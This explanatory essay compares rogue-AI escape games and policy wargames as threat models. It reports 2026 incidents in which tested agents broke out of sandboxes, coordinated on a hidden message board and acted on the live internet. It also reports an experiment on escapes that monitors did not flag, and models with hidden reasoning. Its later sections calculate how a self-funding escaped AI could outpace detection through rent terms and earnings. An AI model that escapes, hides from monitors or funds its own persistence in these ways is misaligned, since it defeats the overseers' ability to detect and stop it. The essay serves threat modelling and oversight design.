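# Rogue AI strategy games and professional wargames compared as threat models

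## Escape games, policy wargames and threat models

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of the people responsible for it. Two kinds of game let people play through what might happen if one emerged. In an escape game, usually a computer game, the player is the rogue AI and tries to survive and grow while humans look for it. Endgame: Singularity, a free strategy game from 2005, is an example. In a wargame, people make the decisions of opposing or cooperating actors in an unfolding conflict or crisis. In recent years, research institutes have run wargames in which officials and experts face crises caused by advanced AI. Robot Insurgency, which the American research organisation RAND ran in 2025, is a wargame that includes a rogue AI.

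The designer of any such game has to decide how humans notice the AI, what it needs to keep running, and whether anyone can stop it. Security specialists call a set of assumptions like these a threat model when someone writes it out and defends it.

### What a threat model contains

A threat model is an explicit account of who or what could cause harm (the actor), with what goal and resources, by what steps, and against which defences. Suppose a small firm worries about its customer records. The actor might be a former employee whose goal is to sell them. The resource is a password that nobody cancelled, the steps are to sign in at night and copy the database, and the defence is a list of sign-ins that a manager reads once a month. Once this is written down, people can dispute it and check details such as whether the password still works.

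A game designer fills in the same five parts without having to justify them. The result is an informal threat model, meaning one that a game's rules or scenario imply but that nobody has defended as a forecast.

One rule of Endgame: Singularity illustrates this. The game has four groups of humans (the intelligence community, scientists, the news media and the general public), each with a suspicion score that measures how alert the group is to the AI. According to Libregamewiki's *Endgame* article, if any score reaches 100%, all of humanity finds and destroys the AI, and the player loses. The rule gives the programmer a way to end the game. Read as a description of the world, it belongs under defences and makes two rather strong claims: that one thoroughly alarmed group is enough to move all the others, and that humanity's search, once it starts, always succeeds. Either claim might be true,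 but the game offers no reason to believe them and doesn't need to.

Wargame scenarios also rest on assumptions, though their designers tend to state more of them. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the Robot Insurgency scenario, in which players learn of a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and water and power systems that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in game time, a briefing identifies the attackers as uncontrolled AI agents that have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. The scenario therefore specifies an actor and some of the steps in the attack. It also fixes the defences, because the story takes place 12 to 18 months ahead and players must assume that technology, geopolitics and known vulnerabilities are much as they are today. It does not specify a goal, since the agents have no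 known motives. On resources, the published summary covers only the agents' spread, not what they run on or who pays for it.

RAND's team does not present any of this as likely. It emphasised loss of control because people often describe the risk as potentially very large, but it conceded that what form the risk would take is unclear.

### Strategy games, wargames and tabletop exercises

In a strategy game, the player decides how to spend limited resources over time, and fixed rules determine what follows. Endgame: Singularity has two resources, processing power and money. The program works out the result of every choice, and a player who loses through bad luck or bad planning can't dispute it.

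A wargame does not need a computer or a winner. Many of the AI wargames are tabletop exercises, which are discussion-based wargames that people play around a table. A facilitator leads the discussion, presents the scenario and, in many exercises, decides the results of the players' actions.

RAND's format, the Day After exercise, needs little setup. A run lasts two hours and involves ten to 16 people, who need no preparation. In Robot Insurgency they play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, which recommends a course of action to the President, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. A subject-matter expert briefs them on the crisis and they ask questions. The facilitator then takes them through their objectives, their options and the possible consequences of each option. In turn 2 the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and the group has another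 briefing and discussion. At the end the facilitator asks the players what they now think of their first response. In some runs the group also works backwards to identify what could have prevented the crisis.

Notetakers record all this. The exercise produces three lists, which RAND analysts later compile from the notes: the judgements the players' decisions depended on, the capabilities the players wished they had, and the plans they wished already existed. The procedure does not test whether a recommended response would have worked. The designers write the scenario in advance, so the agents spread in turn 2 regardless of what the players recommended in turn 1.

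### What the games are for

Endgame: Singularity began as an entry in PyWeek, a contest in which programmers have a week to make a complete game. Its developer wrote it in August 2005 under the name Evil Mr Henry Software, and version 1.1 came out in June 2025. Hobby and commercial games have to be enjoyable and possible to win, so their numbers shouldn't be read as their designers' estimates of real risks. Endgame: Singularity has six difficulty levels, from "very easy" to "Impossible", which let the player choose how dangerous humanity is to the AI. If testers always lose in the first ten minutes, a designer will lower the detection rate without changing any opinion about AI. The need to keep players interested also biases these games towards slow detection. A game in which the engineers notice the AI on the first morning and switch it off might be sound threat modelling, but it would give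 players little reason to return.

An exercise has to produce useful discussion in a few hours. Girven, writing about RAND's series, gives its goal as "not prediction but preparedness". Smith and colleagues write that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which by one common definition means AI that performs every intellectual task at least as well as a human, does not yet exist, and that experts disagree about what would count. They expect US policy on AGI to develop mostly in response to crises, and less through laws that anticipate them. They argue that games suit such a problem because players' decisions and disagreements can reveal which factors matter before anyone can measure them. If nobody knows which expertise will be relevant, it makes sense to put the same crisis to many different groups, and a short format makes that easier.

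That purpose also distorts the threat model. The crisis must be grave enough to occupy the President's advisers, and it must last into turn 2. If the rogue AI ran out of money, crashed or drew a system administrator's attention, the players would have too little to do. Readers therefore can't treat the AI's success in Robot Insurgency as a finding, any more than a player's victory in Endgame: Singularity.

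Playing for only a few hours also limits how carefully anyone can work out consequences. A commenter on the online post *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* compares a game of an hour and a half with an earlier wargame of more than six hours by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the development of AI. The commenter thought the shorter game taught about as much, but complained that results in both depended on what the game master had time to decide on the spot. The commenter wanted accurate responses to players' more inventive strategies.

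The AI Futures Project's own exercise is a partial exception to what I would otherwise be a clean contrast between forecasting and gaming.

The exercise starts in April 2027 of *AI 2027*, the scenario that the AI Futures Project published as a forecast. On its *About Us* page, the group defends this starting point as the last moment in the scenario that feels close to a robust prediction. The participants decide what happens afterwards.

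### The cases

In Endgame: Singularity, the player is an AI that came into being by accident and must hide while it earns money, builds computing sites and does research. Smaller escape games include Endgame: Singularity II, a third-party version for phones, and Universal Paperclips, a 2017 browser game by Frank Lantz. The AI in Universal Paperclips does not need to hide, because its owners trust it more as it makes more paperclips.

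The Treacherous Turn (2023), a tabletop role-playing game, falls between the two kinds. The players jointly act as a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, and a game master runs the rest of the world.

A group of academics has been developing Intelligence Rising since 2019, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Using cards and dice, players act as government leaders and company executives while advanced AI develops.

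At the start of the AI Futures exercise, a US company has just built a superhuman AI coder, and China has stolen its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run a copy. One participant plays the AI, and *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* is a first-hand account by someone who had that role.

| Case | Year | Who plays | Who controls the AI | How a run ends | Runs reported |
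|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endgame: Singularity | 2005; version 1.1 in 2025 | One person | The player | Loss if any group's suspicion reaches 100%; win if the AI researches "apotheosis" and leaves physical reality behind | No count |
| Universal Paperclips | 2017 | One person | The player | The AI has turned the universe into paperclips | No count |
| The Treacherous Turn | 2023 | A small group and a game master | The players jointly | Depends on the story the group plays | No count |
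| Robot Insurgency (RAND) | 2025 | Current and former officials, policy analysts | Nobody; the designers script it | Discussion after turn 2 | 4 |
| Intelligence Rising | Since 2019 | People in the roles of government leaders and executives | The facilitators | Facilitators close the session with a debrief | 43 |
| AI Futures exercise | By 2025 | 8–14 people; past players include AI researchers, congressional staffers and journalists | One participant | Usually with superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task | Over 30 |
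| Ottawa scenarios workshop | Held 2025, report 2026 | About 30 officials, AI researchers and industry representatives | Nobody; a background paper describes it | Discussion and recommendations | 1 |

The program determines when a run of Endgame: Singularity ends and who has won, whereas the players in a policy wargame may judge the outcome together. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a run in Washington that used the AI 2027 scenario. No rule decided the outcome, but at the end the players largely agreed that the rogue superintelligence would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else, perhaps by a method none of them could think of.

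Who takes part also matters. Smith and colleagues' participant counts for the four runs of Robot Insurgency add up to 50 people, of whom 17 were current or former government principals or staff and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix varied widely, from 11 government participants and no analysts in the fourth run to one government staff member and 11 analysts in the third. Some of what the exercise records about how officials would react is therefore what analysts think officials would do.

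The published runs are a small part of the activity. According to RAND's *Day After AGI Games* page, its AGI centre has run hundreds of simulations of many different crises. Two of RAND's 2026 reports use the same format for threats from human actors. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises with 119 participants on AI-made biological threats. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), senior German, Dutch and French officials played cabinet members while criminals exploited a fictional AI model that the players' own government had backed. The table leaves out both reports because neither includes a rogue AI.

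The Ottawa workshop did include a rogue AI, as a written scenario. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, reports on the one-day event, which the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, hosted with the Canadian government's Privy Council Office in March 2025. The participants considered five scenarios for 2030, from a stall in AI progress to "Rogue ASI", one or more superintelligences that nobody can control. The workshop was closer to a seminar than to a wargame, but it presented the same threat to the same sort of people.

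Other exercises are harder to examine. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, built one around ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. Signs of foreign interference appeared as the scenario went on, according to IST's *Responding to the Unknown*. AI companies plan in private. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other firms were working through scenarios for the political aftermath of an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack. One possible cause it names is a swarm of rogue agents that breaks out of a company's internal testing environment. OpenAI confirmed that it runs preparedness exercises and said it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

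### The questions for comparison

Endgame: Singularity ends at roughly the point where RAND's Robot Insurgency begins. The computer game covers the time before humans know about the AI, and the player loses once they find out. Players of Robot Insurgency start after the attack, and by turn 2 they are dealing with an AI that has already spread everywhere. A comparison has to go question by question, because for some questions only one of the two kinds of game is very useful.

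Much of an escape game is about detection, meaning whether anyone notices that something unauthorised is happening, but this stage is largely over before Robot Insurgency starts. An AI also needs compute, meaning processors and time to run on them, and this has to be paid for. A player of Endgame: Singularity thinks about this constantly, while RAND's scenario takes the agents' spread as given.

Policy wargames handle attribution, which means establishing who or what is responsible, better than escape games do. The player of an escape game already knows who is responsible, while RAND's players have to advise the President before they know whether they face China, terrorists or a machine. Escalation, a move by any party to a more forceful or riskier kind of action, needs several parties who can frighten one another, and Intelligence Rising and the AI Futures exercise both include them.

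Escape games and policy wargames come closest to contradicting each other on shutdown. In Endgame: Singularity, humanity always destroys the AI once suspicion reaches its maximum, whereas many of RAND's players thought an effective response to the agents might be nearly impossible. Part of that disagreement comes from differences in the AI's goals and abilities, and in who decides them. The AI in an escape game is as cunning as its player. The AI in Robot Insurgency follows a script, and the AI in the AI Futures exercise is played by a participant trying to imagine a mind much better than their own.

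## How a hidden AI is detected

A large part of the rules of Endgame: Singularity covers how humans discover that the AI exists. The rules reduce detection to a daily chance that the player can look up, which makes the game unusually easy to compare with real cases. Such cases have been available since the summer of 2026. AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with software tools) went beyond their limits during tests at two organisations, and both organisations published accounts of what happened.

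### The rules of Endgame: Singularity

In a forum thread started by a player (JWFokker, 2007), the game's developer explained that each of the game's four groups of humans has a separate chance of discovering each of the AI's computing sites, which the game calls bases. The program tests these chances every day at midnight. If a group finds a site, the AI loses it and that group becomes more suspicious. A more suspicious group is more likely to find the AI's other sites because, as the developer put it, "Detection is easier if people are looking for you." Suspicion fades with time.

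No group can find anything before day 23. After that, each new site is safe for as long as it took to build, so a base that takes 14 days to construct runs for its first 14 days without risk. The player can also lower the chance of detection by doing research, adding reactors and security equipment, or moving off Earth, where the covert agencies concentrate.

In the 2010 version of the game, a group's suspicion rises by 10 percentage points each time that group finds a site, according to Debian's copy of the source file *player.py*. The program checks the groups in turn and stops at the first one that finds the site, so each discovery raises the suspicion of only one of the four groups. Every night, each group's suspicion drops by a fixed share of its current level.

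| Group | Share of suspicion that fades each day | Time for suspicion to halve | Discoveries that would hold suspicion at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 2% | About 5 weeks | One every 5 days |
| News media | 1.5% | About 6½ weeks | One every 6 or 7 days |
| Scientists | 1% | About 10 weeks | One every 10 days |
| Covert agencies | 0.5% | About 20 weeks | One every 20 days |

The last column follows from the other numbers. At 100%, the covert agencies' suspicion falls by half a point a day and each discovery adds 10 points, so one discovery every 20 days cancels the decline. The public can discover sites four times as often before its suspicion stops falling. The file does not contain the formula for how suspicion raises a site's chance of being discovered, which the program calculates elsewhere.

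Players soon found ways around the rules. One advised newcomers in the 2007 thread to build ten extra sites at once, run them through the safe period and destroy nine of them around day 22. This would fail on normal difficulty in the 2010 code, where the safe period ends early if the AI has more than ten finished sites. The ten extra sites and the starting base make eleven. On the hardest setting, two finished sites end it. In a comment in the code, a programmer complains that "Impossible" still allows a useful number of bases and says this will have to be fixed.

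The player also knows a great deal that a real AI would not. Opening a base shows its current chance of discovery, and the code grades the danger from each group by projecting whether suspicion will reach 100% within ten days or within a hundred. This still confused beginners such as Werner291 (2012), who could not work out in *Like the game so far, more documentation would be nice though* what makes a base more visible. Another participant replied that anyone can read the rates in the game's text files. A real AI in hiding would have to guess how well humans were looking for it and might be caught because it guessed wrong, a kind of mistake the game leaves out.

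### What the daily chances add up to

In the 2007 thread, the developer said that a small warehouse holds 25 processors and has a total detection chance of 3.5% a day, while a large one holds 65 and has a chance of 5.5%. Each percentage is the chance that humans will find a site within the next day if it is still hidden.

If humans have a constant daily probability h of finding a site, it stays hidden for n days with probability (1 − h)ⁿ. Humans will have found half of such sites after ln 0.5 ÷ ln(1 − h) days, or about 19 days for small warehouses and about 12 for large ones.

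A single large warehouse is therefore riskier than a single small one, but large warehouses can be safer when the AI needs a fixed amount of computing. Thirteen small warehouses and five large ones both hold 325 processors. The chance of at least one discovery a day is 1 − 0.965¹³, or 37%, with the small sites and 1 − 0.945⁵, or 25%, with the large ones. This is why the developer recommended larger bases. The calculation assumes that every site is past its safe period, that suspicion stays constant and that discoveries are independent, so finding one site doesn't change the chance of finding another that day.

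The 25% figure does not show that the AI loses more processors by following this advice, on average about 18 a day from the large warehouses compared with about 11 from the small ones. Large sites are still the better choice in the 2010 code, because a discovery adds 10 points of suspicion whatever the size of the site. Real investigators would probably be more alarmed by a large secret computing centre than by a small one, and if so, much of the advantage would disappear.

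Combining the 2007 chances of discovery with the 2010 code shows how a run goes wrong. This calculation assumes that discoveries fall equally on the four groups, that the player replaces each lost site at once and that suspicion does not raise the chances. On average, the covert agencies' suspicion would pass 100% after about 116 days with 13 small warehouses, or about 260 days with five large ones. In the actual game, rising suspicion shortens both times, as players in the thread described. One complained that humans were "finding a base every other day", close to the average for 13 small warehouses, and that it was hard to last 200 days. Another called it an ever-increasing spiral.

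Some players disliked how little they could do about detection. In *Game-play*, a post to the developers' mailing list, Tetar (2012) objected that people lost through a bad run of random numbers and could not defend their bases. The only reliable method was slow and boring. Idle bases were discovered at half the usual rate, and Tetar wanted to reduce that to a fifth. Phil Bordelon, one of the developers, worried that players would then switch their bases on and off even more than they already did. He suggested that a reactivated base should be fully visible at once but regain its computing power gradually. Both assumed that an AI's activity exposes it, which is more plausible than a fixed chance of discovery per building.

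### Human intruders as a yardstick

People who break into computer networks also try to stay unnoticed, and security companies publish a median "dwell time", the number of days between an intruder's entry and its discovery. If the median is d days and the daily chance of discovery, h, is constant, then h = 1 − 0.5^(1/d). A median of 10 days gives a daily chance of 6.7%, 30 days gives 2.3%, and 100 days gives 0.7%. If defenders had the same daily chance of finding an intruder as the human searchers have of finding a small warehouse, the median dwell time would be about 19 days.

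The published median time to detection is likely to make detection look faster than it is, because it covers only the intrusions that somebody found. If there are 100 break-ins and defenders eventually discover 60, the published median is the time by which they had found 30. They don't find half of all the break-ins until the fiftieth discovery, which may come much later. If they discover fewer than 50, they never find half, even if the published median is short. Some intruders also reveal themselves, for example by demanding a ransom, which an AI trying to stay hidden would have no reason to do.

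A constant daily chance of discovery is also a problem because some sites are better hidden than others. Suppose half of an AI's sites are careless and have a 10% chance of discovery each day, while the other half are well hidden and have a 1% chance. The average on the first day is 5.5%, the same as for a large warehouse. After 100 days, humans would have found all but about 0.3% of ordinary large warehouses, but 18% of the mixed group would still be running, nearly all of them well hidden. The careless sites produce most of the discoveries and so most of the statistics. A designer who set the game's rate from dwell times would get the early losses about right but badly underestimate how long the best-hidden sites last.

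### How two organisations noticed their own agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, one of them a research model for internal use only. It ran the tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to have no internet access, and had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The models got out and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI describes the break-in as an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the board, and about 700 took part in the attack (Jackson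 and Ford, *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, 2026).

OpenAI could have noticed earlier. Its agents began communicating with one another in unexpected ways in May and caused an outage in early July. Jackson and Ford write that an internal team saw an agent using the message board in late May, at least a month before the break-in. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

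Endgame: Singularity cannot represent that month, because a site in the game is either hidden or found. At OpenAI, somebody saw the activity, but the organisation did not understand what it meant. A low daily chance of detection could result from failing to notice something or from failing to recognise it as dangerous. The remedies differ, since better sensors will not help people who already have the evidence and do not act on it.

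The second case went better. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had set agents a cybersecurity challenge and deliberately given them internet access. Some agents went beyond the task and acted against real people and organisations, though none escaped. On 28 July 2026, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving the research systems and contained the incident within about an hour. In ten of the challenge's 122 runs, an agent had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet. The hour measures how fast AISI responded after the discovery, not how long the agents went unnoticed.

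In both cases the organisation running the AI detected it. The game leaves out that role. Its four groups are all outsiders, and none of them owns the machines, pays for the electricity or reads the network logs. This suits the game's story, in which the AI came into being by accident and nobody is responsible for it. But when a company has trained a model and runs it on its own computers, the operator is best placed to detect it, and a threat model that leaves the operator out will probably underestimate how soon someone could notice.

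### What one discovery leads to

The figures of 37% and 25% depend on the sites being independent, but the agents in the 2026 incidents were not independent. AISI's team noticed some odd transfers, investigated, and found ten runs. OpenAI began by investigating unexpected behaviour by its models and went on to identify further outside organisations whose exposed login details the agents had used. Agents running on the same model with the same task are likely to behave alike and leave similar traces. If they also talk to one another, any one of them can lead investigators to the rest.

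Suppose that the 13 small warehouses are perfectly linked, so that humans find either all of them or none. The chance of a discovery on a given day falls from 37% to 3.5%, but a discovery now means the AI loses every site. On average, the AI still loses a little under half a site per day. When the sites are independent, it has frequent small losses, and the player's skill lies in repairing them quickly, whereas an AI with linked sites will probably lose nothing for a few weeks and then lose everything at once. Real copies of an AI would be partly linked, so the game makes discovery too frequent and too easy to survive.

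The game connects its sites to some extent. Each discovery raises one group's suspicion, which increases that group's chance of finding every other site from then on. One player in the 2007 thread lost all ten of their lunar bases in a row, which could have been due to suspicion or bad luck. The 2010 code also records where the two most recent discoveries were made and refreshes the detection chances on the map, so humans apparently learn something about where to look. But they learn nothing about what they have found, and they never read a captured computer's records to see which machines it was in contact with.

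Real investigators could read more than 70,000 messages and files that OpenAI's agents had posted on their board. Outsiders can sometimes reconstruct events too. For *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) spent 48 hours using public data to piece together reported activity by OpenAI agents between March and September, though some of the records had gone. Missing records limit what investigators can learn from a discovery, but the game's assumption that they learn only a location is its weakest detection rule. It also favours the AI, because a player can lose a warehouse every few days for months without humanity ever working out how the warehouses are connected.

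### Whether alarm fades

A patient player can wait for suspicion to fall to zero, which leaves humanity only as watchful as it was on the first day. One participant in the 2007 thread described destroying every base except two small ones in the Antarctic whenever the scientists became too alarmed, then carrying on once their suspicion was gone.

Something like this happened at OpenAI, where the observation in late May had not led to effective action by July. Attention is scarce and people move on to other work. After a serious incident, however, organisations change their systems, and those changes remain when staff stop worrying. AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests, and before resuming most of its testing around the start of October, it restricted internet access, redesigned its evaluations and began monitoring them in real time (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating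 dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

A single suspicion score can't represent both alertness and defences. A better rule would score them separately, with alertness fading as suspicion does now and defences rising after each serious discovery and rarely falling. Hiding in the Antarctic would still help, but each scare would make the game slightly harder for the AI from then on. Under the current rules, the AI's research makes it harder to find, while humans have no research of their own.

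In Rogue AI Simulator, another escape game, the AI runs a research facility for a Department of Science. The department knows the AI exists, so the humans' suspicion concerns its intentions. In the description reproduced in MobyGames' *Rogue AI Simulator*, the publisher warns that the humans "will NEVER stop being suspicious of you". The player can pretend to obey until the end, or be openly hostile and risk an early defensive response. This is closer to the position of a developer testing its own model, and it makes good behaviour a form of concealment, which it is not in Endgame: Singularity. awarewolfgames presents *rogue subroutine*, a smaller game, as a homage to Endgame: Singularity. It keeps the hidden bases but lets the player disrupt the human search, which makes detection a contest between two sides, whereas the older game treats it more as a background hazard.

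### What monitors catch

AISI calls an AI system monitorable to the extent that monitors can catch it when it does something undesirable. In addition to ordinary network security, companies now commonly use one AI model to monitor another. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes how the monitor reviews the agent's actions and the reasoning text in which the agent plans them, so that it can stop the agent before it causes harm. The escape games have no equivalent to this monitoring of behaviour, which is often applied to an AI whose location is already known. The humans in those games look for computers instead.

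*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news summary by 凤凰网科技, describes an AISI experiment in which researchers told models to try to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but did not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by one recent model, Claude Mythos 5.2, succeeded without triggering an alarm. The figure was below 15% for earlier models and 32% for a newer model that AISI identifies only by a code name. The monitor caught nearly every case where escaping required the most complex actions.

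The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64% of that model's runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, about 16% of all runs there ended in an unflagged escape. The test used a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the model was following instructions, so the result shows what the model can do rather than what it tends to do. The monitor didn't necessarily catch the other 55%, since some of those attempts may have failed.

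This figure is also a chance per attempt, while the game uses a chance per day. A rogue AI would have to succeed repeatedly. If it needed three unflagged successes in a row, each with an independent 45% chance, it would get them about 9% of the time. Independence is doubtful here as well, because a monitor that misses something once may well miss it every time.

Another difficulty is that monitors have less reasoning text to read when a model can work out more without writing it down. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at keeping specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of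 words.

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight was likely to change. A follow-up, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026), found that many of the properties monitoring relies on were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". AISI still considers monitoring useful, but acknowledges in its introductory *Technical primer* (2026) that many of the techniques are new and their limits poorly understood. In Endgame: Singularity, detection also gets harder as the AI improves, and that assumption holds up rather well.

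A monitor can detect a hidden AI only if it is switched on. OpenAI maintains in its report on the July break-in that the safeguards it uses for its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. If so, the company had the means to detect the behaviour but was not using them in those tests. It now plans to monitor its models' reasoning more widely. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that laboratories reacted to the summer's incidents by locking systems down, while their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do.

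Monitoring also produces false alarms. Suppose a monitor reads a million agent actions a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand. Staff then face a thousand false alarms a day, and they will be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive or stop reading its alerts closely. In Endgame: Singularity, no group ever raises a false alarm, so the game leaves out the main reason people fail to act on evidence they already have.

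### How wargames handle discovery

In policy wargames, the scenario or the facilitator usually announces the AI at a point the designers have chosen, so no dice roll decides whether humans notice it. Robot Insurgency's players learn of the AI from a briefing, and the Ottawa workshop's participants learned of theirs from a background paper.

This shortcut is sensible for exercises about how a government should respond. If the players had a 3.5% chance each day of noticing anything, a two-hour session might end before they did. But it means a policy wargame offers no evidence about whether humans would notice a rogue AI in time, and it could easily leave readers thinking that the warning will arrive as a clear briefing from an expert.

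A few exercises leave more room for doubt. In a run of the AI Futures exercise, safety tests missed a misaligned AI, so the players who relied on them misjudged it. In the Institute for Security and Technology's exercise, players had ambiguous intelligence and had to decide whether there was a crisis at all, which is much closer to OpenAI's position in May 2026.

That decision would be easy to add to a tabletop exercise. Over the first half hour, the facilitator could hand out reports of, for example, an unexplained outage, an odd message between two agents and a spike in network traffic, along with several reports that have harmless causes. The players would have to choose which to investigate with a small staff, and whether to stop valuable work while they did. Some groups would act on a false alarm, and others would miss the real incident and learn about it from the company whose systems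 the agents had entered.

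## How an escaped AI gets computing power and money

Losing a warehouse every few days is a minor problem for an AI that can build two in the same time. Survival depends on replacement as well as concealment, and replacement takes compute and usually money. Endgame: Singularity has detailed rules for both. Since 2025, researchers have also measured how well real AI systems can do some of the tasks involved, which provides some evidence to compare with the game's rules.

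### The economy of Endgame: Singularity

A new game of *singularity* starts with two bases in North America, according to Ubuntu's manual page. The AI can use its processors to do paid jobs, carry out research or build more bases. Money buys sites and hardware. Research leads to better-paid jobs, faster processors and safer places to put them, including bases off Earth, where some of the research has to be done. Charlie Nolan, who wrote the game's hardest difficulty level, explained in mordant23's 2012 thread *Thanks for the game!* that maintaining bases also takes money and processor time.

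According to Tetar's 2012 post on game balance, the lowest-paid jobs pay 5. Researching "Personal Identification" costs 300 and qualifies the AI for jobs that pay four times as much. A well-informed player qualifies in under four days. Tetar thought this advantage was too large because players who didn't know about it needed four times as many processors to earn the same income.

Hardware prices vary even more. Filling a small warehouse with 25 ordinary PCs costs 27,500 and takes four days, while a datacentre base with the power of 35 PCs costs 1,500 and takes one day. The cost per processor is 1,100 in the warehouse and about 43 in the datacentre. If the better jobs pay 20 per processor per day, which is the natural reading of Tetar's figures, the datacentre pays for itself in about two days and the warehouse in 55. Players had worked this out by 2007, when one of them, in a thread that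 JWFokker started, told beginners to get datacentres as soon as they could, ignore small warehouses and keep 3,000 to 6,000 in cash in case humans found a base.

Once the AI has good jobs and cheap processors, its growth compounds. Another player in that thread enjoyed seeing new research arrive "in weeks, then days, then hours", and the developer replied that this was the theme of the game. A research project that takes a week will take an hour once the AI has 168 times as much processing power, which is between seven and eight doublings. If later projects are harder, reaching that speed takes more processing power.

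The acceleration is uneven, though. Mestre Lion, replying to Tetar, described a "gigantic" gap in the middle of the game, where everything is too expensive and the player can't progress. The gap ends with the first quantum computer or the research for "Expert Jobs", whichever comes first. The AI then completes all the remaining research in a few hours and has more or less won. So the take-off in Endgame: Singularity comes mainly from one or two breakthroughs that a programmer put in the list of technologies, and much less from gradual reinvestment.

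The prices, like the detection rates, have to suit the difficulty level. Nolan wanted near-perfect play to win 90% of the time on "Ultra Hard" and 10% on "Impossible".

Late in the game, the amounts of money become absurd. One player in the 2007 thread left the program running, reached three quadrillion in cash and remarked that "there isn't that much money in the world". The final total was about four million quadrillion dollars, or roughly 40 million years of the world's present economic output. The developer defended this by saying that "money" also stands for various physical resources, but admitted that nobody should be earning interest on those. Interest is only partly responsible, because jobs in the game also pay the same rate however many processors do them, so the AI can never run out of customers.

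In Universal Paperclips, the AI needs money only while humans still matter. According to the Universal Paperclips Wiki, an AI that has run out of money and can't get more may beg for wire, which loses it some of its owners' trust but lets it continue. Endgame: Singularity has no equivalent, because nobody in that game wants the AI to succeed. The first stage of Universal Paperclips ends when the AI releases a swarm of "HypnoDrones". After that, trust is useless, and the AI has to manage electricity and raw material instead. To start exploring space, it needs 10 million megawatt-seconds of energy and five octillion paperclips. A one-gigawatt power station would supply that energy in under three hours, while the paperclips, at a gram each, would weigh nearly as much as the Earth. The quantities aren't meant seriously, but the order of events makes sense, because an AI needs money only while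 other people own the things it wants.

### When growth outruns losses

Suppose an AI reinvests what it earns to increase its number of processors by a fraction g each day, and loses a fraction h each day to discovery. If it has N processors today, it will have about N × (1 + g − h) tomorrow, so its capacity grows only if g is greater than h.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) states the same condition for AI agents that earn the money to run themselves: a family of copies can persist when new copies start up faster than people take them down. It also gives a break-even condition for a single copy, whose expected revenue must at least cover its costs, including running the model, outside tools, cloud servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. An agent that only breaks even can stay where it is indefinitely if nobody finds it, but it has no money left to replace a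 copy that somebody finds.

If an AI rents a processor for $2 an hour and earns $3 an hour with it, it has a surplus of $24 a day. A month's rent on a second processor is $1,440, which takes 60 days to save, so the growth rate g is 1/60, or about 1.7% a day. If the AI's sites have the 3.5% daily detection probability of a small warehouse in Endgame: Singularity, it loses processors about twice as fast as it adds them, and half of its capacity will be gone in about five weeks. To stay level, it would have to earn about $4.10 an hour, slightly more than double its rent.

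Most of the difficulty comes from paying a month in advance. With rent c and earnings r per hour, and T days of rent due in advance, the growth rate is

g = (r − c) ÷ (c × T).

If the seller bills by the day, the AI needs only $48 to start a second processor and can save that in two days, so g rises to 50%. If the seller requires payment two weeks in advance, growth and losses are about equal. Whether the AI multiplies or dies out may therefore depend more on payment terms than on the price of processors. Neither kind of game has a rule about payment terms.

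The prices in the example are close to real ones. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) lists $1 to $2 an hour for an A100, a processor designed for AI, and $5 to $8 an hour for two of the newer H100s. Figures for earnings are much harder to find. Qu and colleagues cite one developer's report of an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week, which is about $1.19 an hour, or ten cents a post. The table applies the formula to an AI that earns this much on rented hardware.

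| Hardware | Rent per hour | Earnings per hour | Rent paid in advance | Daily growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative processor | $2 | $3 | 30 days | 1.7% |
| Illustrative processor | $2 | $3 | 7 days | 7.1% |
| Illustrative processor | $2 | $3 | 1 day | 50% |
| One A100, low price | $1 | $1.19 | 30 days | 0.6% |
| One A100, high price | $2 | $1.19 | Any | None (loses $0.81 an hour) |
| Two H100s, low price | $5 | $1.19 | Any | None (loses $3.81 an hour) |

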